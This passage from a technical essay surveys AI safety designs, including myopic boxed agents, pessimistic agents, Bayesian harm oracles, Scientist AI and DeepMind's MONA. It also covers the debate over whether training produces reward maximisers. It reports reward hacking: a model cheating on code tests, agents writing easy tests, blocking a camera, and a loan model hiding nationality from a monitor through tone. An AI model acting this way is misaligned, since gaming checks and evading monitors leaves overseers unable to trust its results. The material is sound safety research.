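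Each feature has a rough engineering counterpart. Developers can train a network only on reward from short episodes. They can also train several networks and have the agent act on the lowest estimate, or have it stop and ask a person when the estimates disagree. None of this requires a prior over all computable worlds. Developers can then use the theory for ideas about what to build and what might go wrong, but they have to run experiments to find out whether a design works.

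Worst-case planning is older than the universal agents. Cohen and Hutter trace it to a 1994 learning method by Heger that maximises the worst possible return, and they report Gaskett's 2003 finding that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Later researchers planned for the worst case within a limited margin of error, but their methods assume that the agent already knows roughly how every state leads to the next. To learn that, the agent would have to visit the failures it is supposed to avoid. The theory is useful even if its proofs do not transfer to neural networks, because it shows that the practical methods lack a way to be cautious about failures that have never happened.

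Cohen's idea for an approximation suits this approach. In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's agent, he imagined an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look foolish. The agent would then not need to check every model. But the precedent theorem requires the true worst case, and an adversary may find no objection only because it searched badly. Experiments would be needed to learn how often that happens, and to test Cohen's intuition that keeping an agent from seizing its own reward takes a much lower β than the theorem requires to prevent catastrophes.

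Experiments also have limits. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those in the test. Cohen and colleagues add that trial and error is not workable when a failure could end humanity. Testing can therefore build trust where failures are common and mild, but it gives much weaker evidence about the rare disasters these designs are meant to prevent.

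A feature might also carry over to neural networks but still not give people what they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised this objection to short horizons in a comment on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. If people want an AI to design molecular machinery, the design must have good effects far in the future, so the process that produces it must in some sense look far ahead. Yudkowsky thought short-sighted parts made no difference to this, since transistors have no model of the future either. BoMAI's designers could answer that the agent gains nothing from those later effects. But the operators would then depend entirely on their own judgment of the design before they built it.

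Caution also has a drawback. One commenter on Cohen and Hutter's post found this an odd kind of conservatism, since no emergency could lead the agent to take extreme action. For example, if nobody has ever raised the fire alarm, a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves that to its mentor, even when the building is burning.

### Whether training produces reward maximisers

Both positions assume that a capable agent would pursue its reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. AIXI is a reward optimiser by construction. In most deep reinforcement learning, however, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights, which makes some actions more likely in some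 situations, and the trained network need not represent reward at all.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has not given it any tendency to act for the sake of button presses. If its goal is to get rubbish into bins, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

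In reply to the objection that training selects networks that earn a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, a network that heads for red objects scores as well as one that pursues reward. His other example is evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim.

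Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it, so a large reward anywhere in the world eventually affects the agent's choices everywhere. Turner argues that such theorems do not apply to real agents, because an agent that tried everything would soon kill itself. This agrees with Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about exploration, but they draw a different conclusion from it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that designers should not ask for such thorough exploration, while Turner concludes that real agents will not explore that way and so may never discover the appeal of seizing their reward.

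Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and take over its reward, but he considers this "not practically relevant to alignment". As far as he knows, real systems do not approach AIXI as reinforcement learning improves them.

If he is right, the problem that the safe designs were meant to solve does not arise, but their guarantees no longer hold either. For example, a network trained in BoMAI's room to write good plans might come to pursue something that correlated with reward, such as plans that succeed. Plans succeed or fail after the door opens, so this network would have a reason to care about the outside world. A network that does not seek reward is not necessarily safe, either. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

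*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes between training, which optimises a network by changing it, and the optimising that a finished network may do through its actions. Only the second continues once training stops. The universal agents in the proofs never stop learning, but they are also designed to choose actions that maximise reward. Turner's argument concerns systems in which reward guides only the training.

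### The replies to Turner

Christiano, whose criticism had changed BoMAI's prior, agreed that trained networks are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but he expected training to push them towards pursuing reward. A network with a good model of the world can do whatever it predicts will earn reward, or it can try to complete the task. The first approach earns more reward whenever the reward doesn't match the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. This pressure would disappear only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition.

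Another commenter answered that early training might determine what the agent pursues. If completing the task and getting reward nearly always coincide at first, the agent may come to pursue the task, the reward or both. An agent that pursues the task and becomes clever enough may avoid experiences that would change its aims, much as a person might avoid an addictive drug.

A small calculation shows what is at stake between them. Suppose a network acts on predicted reward with probability $p$ and otherwise tries to complete the task, and that acting on predicted reward earns $\Delta$ more on average. Suppose also that a single adjustable number $\theta$ determines $p$ through the usual S-shaped curve. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts a network directly towards higher expected reward, then changes $\theta$ in proportion to

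$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]=p\,(1-p)\,\Delta,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

If the scorer makes an exploitable mistake worth one unit of reward in 1 per cent of episodes, $\Delta$ is 0.01. The gradient is then 0.0025 when $p$ is one half, but about $10^{-8}$, or 250,000 times smaller, when $p$ is one in a million. Christiano's argument is therefore strong if reward-seeking is already fairly common in the network's behaviour, while Turner's is strong if it is almost absent or if the scorer makes no mistakes the network could exploit.

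It is harder to assume a tiny $p$ for language models. Turner set them aside in his essay, saying he had not yet analysed how prior training on text would change the argument. In late 2025 he withdrew part of his reasoning because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so reward-seeking might already be present for training to strengthen. He still predicted that, without special encouragement, ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that mainly pursues its own reward signal.

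People also disagree about what would count as evidence. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's essay in a review, later wrote that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on automatic tests of its code. Turner classes such behaviour as exploiting a badly specified task, which does not require any interest in the reward itself. Either motive can lead to the same cheating, so it is hard to tell them apart.

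The type of algorithm also matters. Turner later limited his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a world-model. A commenter asked about Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network. A Q-learning agent does choose the action with the highest predicted reward. But it learns these predictions from its own experience, and it has no explicit world-model to help it discover that it could seize the source of the reward.

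In a later comment on his essay, Turner described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, claimed that trained agents maximise reward by default and cited a paper by Cohen on agents that intervene in their reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, but Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained agents themselves maximise reward.

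One of Turner's critics, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed with the basic point but said that paper had already made it by stressing that nobody knows how to train an agent that optimises a specified reward. Turner's essay shows that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained network will be a reward maximiser, but it doesn't show that reward maximisers are unlikely. How likely they are may differ between a small network that starts from random weights and a language model that has read about reward.

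### Where the views part

These disagreements come down to questions that experiments can at least partly answer:

- Can a neural network supply the beliefs that the proofs need, including sensible weights on improbable disasters? The hope that better heuristics will rescue the pessimistic agent depends on this.
- Does a network trained in short, sealed episodes stay indifferent to the outside world? If Christiano is right that training favours reward-seeking, this may actually help BoMAI's design, because an agent that pursues only the episode's reward has no use for anything later. Turner's argument gives less reason for confidence.
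- Does worst-case planning still prevent harm when the beliefs behind it are approximate?
- Do deep agents ask for help before their first serious mistake, or only after they have learned from it?
- Can deep agents that seek knowledge explore without doing damage?

The guarantees do not all need the same premises. By BoMAI's safety theorem, for example, the chosen world-model becomes benign however the agent picks its actions, so BoMAI needs exact planning only to match its mentor. But a benign model makes the agent harmless only if the agent chooses its actions to get the reward that the model predicts within the episode. Turner's argument casts doubt on whether neural networks would do this.

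| Premise | Boxed myopic agent | Pessimistic agent | Knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA) | What a deep system has instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model included | Yes; the mentor's policy too, for performance | Yes; the mentor's policy too, for performance | Yes | A flexible network that may not match the world at any setting of its weights |
| Exact posterior | To pick the most probable model and decide when to explore | To find the models that cover β of its belief | To measure information gain | One set of trained weights, or the disagreement among several networks |
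| Exact planning | For performance only | For performance, and to recognise plans whose worst case is zero | To explore optimally | A learned policy, sometimes with a limited search |
| Actions chosen for the stated objective | Reward within the episode | Worst-case reward | Information | Whatever tendencies training produced |
| Sealed box | Yes | No | No | A software sandbox, or training that ignores later rewards |
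| Trustworthy mentor | For exploration and as the standard of performance | For safety and as the standard of performance | No | People who give demonstrations, feedback or approval, with limited time and attention |

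## Can a neural network supply the beliefs the proofs need?

The proofs require an agent's predictions to be accurate on average, so that it can plan, and its posterior to keep some weight on rare, dangerous hypotheses, so that it can be careful. Neural networks come close to the required accuracy in small experiments where researchers can calculate the right answer. But ordinary training gives little reason to expect a network to keep weight on rare hypotheses, because its average error hardly changes when it drops one that almost never matters.

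### Learning to predict like a Bayesian

A network can learn to predict as a Bayesian mixture does without storing a list of models. Suppose an engineer generates millions of button histories, half from buttons that give a reward with probability 0.9 and half from buttons that give one with probability 0.3. The engineer trains a network to predict the result of each press from the results before it, using the log-loss, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Of the histories that begin with a reward, three quarters continue with another, so the network minimises its loss by predicting a second reward with probability 0.75. This matches the Bayesian agent's answer, with the training data serving as the prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a network as approximating the output of Bayes' rule without applying the rule to an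 explicit prior.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter, Orseau and colleagues applied this method to the kind of prior AIXI uses. They generated random programs, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for such data, so they compared the networks with a loose bound calculated from the programs. All the networks beat the bound, though they did worse on the outputs of longer programs.

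The team also used simpler data for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. A large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched that predictor on sequences of 256 steps, the length used in training. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 steps, where the exact predictor would still have worked.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured the remaining error more closely. In one task, a transformer is given pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs and must predict the partner of a new input. After 15 pairs, five outputs are left, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 1/5. The network trained on only 100,000 of the roughly $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible matchings, so it could not have memorised them all. Its predictions differed from the exact ones by a Kullback-Leibler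 divergence of about 0.0012 bits. On a second task, tracking a hidden state that changes at random, the divergence was about 0.00016 bits.

These errors are small for prediction, but they are large compared with the weights of the unlikely hypotheses that a pessimistic agent must consider. In the matching task, the transformer misplaced about 2.7 per cent of its probability relative to Bayes' rule, which is 27,000 times the weight of a one-in-a-million hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues also limit their claim to step-by-step tasks like this one, and do not claim that the network performs Bayesian inference over models in general.

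Other experiments on small, artificial tasks agree with theirs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) fitted a Bayesian model to transformers on three tasks and found correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 between the model's posterior and a measure of the transformers' behaviour. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) and *Universal priors* (2026) also report transformers that stay close to the exact Bayesian answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises work by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to output a whole posterior over hidden quantities. These posteriors often matched or approached those from standard sampling methods, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data. This is the most encouraging result for the safety proofs, but it concerns small statistical models,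 not posteriors over whole environments.

Large language models are harder to test because nobody knows the exact posterior for ordinary text. Researchers can still check whether a model's predictions drift, because a Bayesian does not expect its own predictions to drift when the order of the observations carries no information. The button agent, for example, starts by predicting a reward with probability 0.6. A reward would raise its next prediction to 0.75 and a failure would lower it to 0.375, so its expected next prediction is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.6. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that the predictions of leading models of the time did not drift over short continuations but, in some settings, drifted over longer ones.

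Those models are old now, but the test still matters because continuations can reveal epistemic uncertainty that a single prediction hides. Suppose one agent is certain that the button gives a reward with probability 0.6, while another thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Both give a single reward a probability of 0.6, but the first gives two rewards in a row a probability of 0.36 and the second gives them 0.45. An engineer could use this difference to measure a network's uncertainty, but only if the network's continuations are consistent with one another. Even if the network predicts accurately, its prior may not be the one the universal agents use, which weighs hypotheses by program length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low log-loss does not show that a network weighs hypotheses this way.

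### Accurate on average, wrong in rare worlds

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what a small average error can conceal. Suppose a network's expected log-loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above the lowest possible, which the exact mixture achieves. If $S$ is the network's total squared prediction error in an environment with prior weight $w$, then

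$$S\ \le\ 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The exact mixture has $\eta=0$, so only the logarithm remains. For an environment with a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is then about 22. If $\eta$ is 0.01 bits, the bound rises to about 11,000.

Li and Teng prove that the $\eta/w$ term is unavoidable by describing a network that comes close to it. The network copies the exact mixture except after one opening passage, which has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. After that passage, the network gives each of the next 10,000 bits a 50 per cent chance of being 1. This adds at most one bit of log-loss per guess, or 10,000 bits in total, but the passage is so rare under the mixture that the expected increase is at most 0.01 bits. In a world that always starts with this passage, the network predicts no better than chance for 10,000 steps.

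The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments weighted by the prior. A developer who tests the network on typical data would therefore see almost nothing wrong. The theorem shows that a network with a low average loss could still fail in this way, but it does not show that real networks do.

### What a capable agent must know

Another argument is based on what an agent can do instead of how it was trained. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem that a sufficiently capable agent's choices are enough to reconstruct a model of its environment.

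Suppose an examiner wants to know the probability $p$ that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain result. To succeed, the agent must either move left and then get the result at most $k$ times in its next $n$ tries of the action in that state, or move right and then get the result more than $k$ times in those tries. The agent's first move shows which option it expects to be easier. As the examiner raises $k$ from zero, the agent switches from right to left near $k=pn$, so the switching point divided by $n$ is an estimate of $p$.

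If the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success, and $p$ is 0.5, 1,000 tries are enough to estimate $p$ to within about 0.022. For a result with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 tries give an error bound of about 0.0016, which is too large to distinguish the result from an impossible one.

The theorem's conditions also leave out the situations that matter most for safety. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes traps. The agent also has to do well on sequences of about $2n$ goals, with no deadline. Cifuentes shows that the result holds even for an agent that cannot see its own state, because moving at random will eventually meet these goals, and notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The examiner recovers only one set of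 probabilities, not how sure the agent is of them or which other models it still considers possible.

### Several networks instead of one

Two common ways to estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty are Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over its adjustable weights. Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate it, often by giving each weight an independent bell curve. A deep ensemble is simpler. It consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. If their outputs for the same input differ, engineers treat the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

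A model with only two weights shows how these methods can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a delivery robot predicts its delay by adding one weight for ice and another for darkness. Ice and darkness always occurred together in its data, so the data give a good estimate of their combined effect but don't show how much is due to each. The table gives the uncertainty of the robot's prediction, as a standard deviation in minutes, when the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1.41.

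| Method | Ice and darkness (familiar) | Ice in daylight (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Independent bell curves | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble, starting values spread by 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, starting values spread by 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

Independent bell curves cannot represent that darkness must matter less if ice matters more. Variational inference, the usual fitting method, makes both curves narrow to avoid combinations that the data rule out. The robot then becomes more confident about the unfamiliar road than about the familiar one.

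The ensemble does better if its starting values are spread as widely as the prior. Every training example changes both weights by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them. The networks' disagreement about ice in daylight is therefore left over from their random starting values. It matches the exact posterior if those values were spread as widely as the prior, and is far too small if the spread was small. Deep networks are much more complicated, but the data do not determine their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs either, so their disagreement there also depends on their design and starting values.

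### Why five networks would miss the same disaster

The safety proof for the pessimistic agent relies on a disaster model, in which reward becomes zero forever after some event $E$. Five networks trained on the same history would probably all leave this model out. Data from before $E$ fit the disaster model and the ordinary model equally well, so gradient descent does not push a network towards either. The network's predictions after $E$ depend on how it extrapolates, and continuing the familiar pattern is usually simpler than adding a special rule for one event. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers similarly favour the simpler of two hypotheses when both explain a sequence.

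Even a perfect sampling method would not help much. In the earlier example, the true environment had a weight of 0.5 and the disaster model had one millionth of that. If each network were an independent draw from the exact posterior, the chance that at least one of five networks would contain the disaster model would be about one in 400,000. For a 95 per cent chance, the engineer would need about six million networks.

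An ensemble might still give some protection if one of its networks happened to predict a low reward after $E$. But the proof requires protection against every sufficiently simple event. Agents that ask for help when their networks disagree have the same weakness, because they won't ask when all the networks make the same mistake.

Li and Teng prove that if rare environments become at most $C$ times as common as in the training data, the error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. This supports a possible remedy, which is to add synthetic examples of rare but important situations to the training data. Grau-Moya's team trained each network on about 64 million sequences. If one in a thousand came from some ordinary world, and the version of that world with a disaster were a million times rarer, the training data would contain an average of 0.064 examples of the disaster. Making such examples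 a thousand times more common would raise the average to 64.

However, the engineer would have to decide which disasters to add, whereas pessimism is meant to cover the ones nobody has thought of. There are about a million possible 20-bit descriptions of events. A network trained on a random selection of disasters might learn that anything unprecedented could be catastrophic, which is close to what the proof requires. Or it might learn to classify as dangerous only events that resemble its examples. Experiments would have to show which it learns.

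### When the true world is missing

Realizability is also harder to justify for a network than for a universal agent. A network that can represent the true world may still never have been trained on anything like it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that an ideally trained predictor converges on the true task as it sees more examples, but the proof assumes the training distribution gives that task some weight.

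A Bayesian agent can become confident in a wrong model when the true one is not among those it considers. Suppose the button gives a reward with probability 0.7, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.3. After 35 rewards in 50 presses, the evidence favours 0.9 over 0.3 by about 10,000 to 1, so the agent becomes almost certain of a model that is too optimistic. BoMAI would then expect to learn almost nothing more and would stop calling its mentor. A pessimistic agent with any fixed β would eventually plan with the wrong model alone.

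Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe how, when data are drawn independently from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the available theories with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Those theories predict typical observations best, but they may be badly wrong about a rare harm, because an error about a very rare event barely increases the divergence.

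### The Bayesian oracle

Their paper mainly aimed to put an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. Their proposed system, a Bayesian oracle, would estimate this limit and block any action for which it is too high. The agent that proposes the actions can be a separate, untrusted system.

Their first method multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. Suppose the delivery robot's leading theory has a weight of 0.90 and gives the shortcut a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, the runner-up has 0.07 and gives 1 per cent, and the disaster theory has 0.03 and gives 100 per cent. The weighted average probability of harm is about 3 per cent, so a system that used the average and blocked actions above 5 per cent would allow the shortcut. The disaster theory has the highest product, so a system using this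 method would take its estimate of 100 per cent and block the shortcut. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from a fixed source, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but they do not prove how much data is enough.

The paper's second method allows the data to change over time. It selects a top set of theories by the querying imitator's rule, with a threshold α, and takes the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate is never too low. Both methods assume realizability. The paper suggests that bounds based on partial explanations, like people's cautious accounts of what could go wrong, might avoid the need for a single theory that explains everything.

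They tested both methods on a small problem in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an explosion ends the run if a reward is too high. There were only 1,024 possible reward rules, so they could use exact Bayesian updating without a neural network. For the second method, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The oracle blocked nearly everything when α was close to zero, and so little when α was close to one that explosions were common. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large α, the oracle usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

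So even with exact beliefs, balancing safety and usefulness was not easy. A network would add its own errors, and Bengio and colleagues say approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They list correcting a network's errors as an open problem, partly because the agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimate of harm.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is trying to turn these ideas into a trained system called Scientist AI. The system's central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives an argument for its safety.

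The first stage rewrites the training data so that the Predictor can distinguish claims from facts. If a web page contains the claim that a medicine is safe, the data record that the claim appears there, and the Predictor assigns a separate probability to the medicine being safe. The Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over such statements. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world, so it should have no incentive to steer events. Finally, a guardrail releases or blocks each answer based on the Predictor's estimates of harm.

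The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind this guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. For illustration, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not directly reward them, but they have not measured either quantity in a trained network.

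The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, so if the posterior underestimates a real hazard, the guarantee does too. The guarantee doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a network that forgot a rare disaster could be making such a mistake. The paper argues separately that the Predictor is accurate in the limit of enough computation, where it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be confident on a query when the posterior is not. But a rare error can still be serious, as Li and Teng's example shows. The Predictor is therefore cautious in a weaker sense than the pessimistic agent, because it is meant to give calibrated probabilities, not to assume the worst case.

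LawZero began in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its starting funds at $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts them at $30 million. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method starting from open-source models, then seek the money to train a system as capable as the agents it would monitor. In September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million to the project and Germany announced €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the July paper as a mathematical framework, and Be Giant still described the system as under construction in late 2026. The July paper gives requirements for the stage that separates claims from facts, but no completed algorithm.

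## Does a neural network trained in short, sealed episodes stay indifferent to the outside world?

BoMAI is myopic because it chooses the policy it expects to earn the most reward before the episode ends, so later events have no bearing on the choice. Training a neural network on short episodes only leaves later reward out of the calculation that adjusts the network's weights. The trained network may still act for the sake of later effects.

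A policy-gradient method makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it credits to that action. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at that step with

$$r_i+\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i+2}+\cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A fully myopic method sets $\gamma$ to 0, which leaves only $r_i$. An action that pays nothing now but a great deal at the next step then gets no credit for the later reward. It gets no penalty either. If the network already tends to take such actions, perhaps because of earlier training, myopic updates give it no reason to stop.

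For example, developers first train language models to predict text one small piece at a time, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the models still produce coherent paragraphs. Researchers have also seen models trained on separate episodes reason about consequences after the episode ends.

### Hidden incentives in myopic training

A training process can also reward later effects without its designers noticing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

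| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current step's reward by 1/2 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. If each step is a separate episode, a myopic agent should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it acts as if reward beyond the episode mattered.

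REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, passed when $\gamma$ was 0, and its agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then ran REINFORCE inside population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, this outer loop replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to their learning rates. It ranks learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. A steady defector earns −1/2 on that step because it also defected on the step before, while a steady cooperator earns 0. Selection therefore favours cooperators, even though the training inside each learner favours defection.

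Agents often failed the test when the population was large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. One was the outer loop's longer time horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one step. The other was a misleading correlation between cooperation and reward. An agent that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to get more reward.

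Q-learning can make this second mistake without any outer loop. With $\gamma$ at 0, it learns the average reward for each action, but in this test its input did not include its previous action. Because it usually repeated its last action, most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which has a reward of 0, and defecting after defecting, which has a reward of −1/2. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters gave it a start that favoured cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

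A second test used prediction instead of reward. The learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made it easy to predict. Plain gradient descent passed, but population-based training again often failed.

The team also simulated a news service in which a small neural network learned to predict which articles users would click. By design, seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in networks that were right more than about 60 per cent of the time. In less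 accurate networks, population-based training caused less drift.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it no longer looks more successful than the others. In the small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although agents in one setting still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news simulation.

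These systems are tiny, and the agent in the main test had a single adjustable number. But the results matter for anyone who wants to train a network in BoMAI's room, because developers who train several agents and keep the best one are running an outer loop by hand. Suppose one agent's conversations make its operators slightly more generous in later episodes. The agent gets no extra reward for this in the current episode, but developers who compare agents by their average reward over a month would keep that agent.

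### MONA

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), developed by a team at Google DeepMind, appears to be the most similar to BoMAI of the systems that people have trained. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the lack of measurement.

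At step $i$, in situation $s_i$, MONA trains the agent towards the action

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left[r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right].$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without approval, a myopic agent would have no reason to do useful preparatory work. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or a model trained on people's judgments, but it must evaluate the action without observing what the action leads to.

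In one of the team's experiments, a language model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that must pass them. An automatic judge scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose the problem is to recognise triangles with two equal sides. If every test uses such a triangle, all the tests are correct, but a program that always answers "true" will pass them.

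The model can earn up to 0.1 for the quality of the tests it writes and up to 1 for code that passes them. Suppose an easy set of tests and a varied set would both earn the full 0.1, but the code would pass all of the easy tests and only 60 per cent of the varied ones. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the varied ones, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA credits the step with 0.1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making its next step easier.

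### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far back training passed those rewards to earlier actions.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write varied tests, then code that solves the problem | Wrote easy tests and poor code | Lower measured reward, but better code on hidden tests |
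| Loan applications | Remove the applicant's nationality, then decide without it | Passed nationality on through the wording | About the best score possible without nationality |
| Camera | Push one box into a hole | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In the loan task, the model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

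To check that nationality was the cause, the researchers changed only that detail in the application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change. This is stronger evidence than the scores because it rules out the possibility that the ordinary agent had simply become better at judging finances.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty may not be why the ordinary agent hid its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions, and the agent still passed nationality on through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that later reward can teach a model to send itself a hidden message, but not that the monitor taught the model to hide it.

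In the camera task, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that pushes in one box in ten steps gets a total of 0.9, while one that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes in 20 steps gets 1.8, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera.

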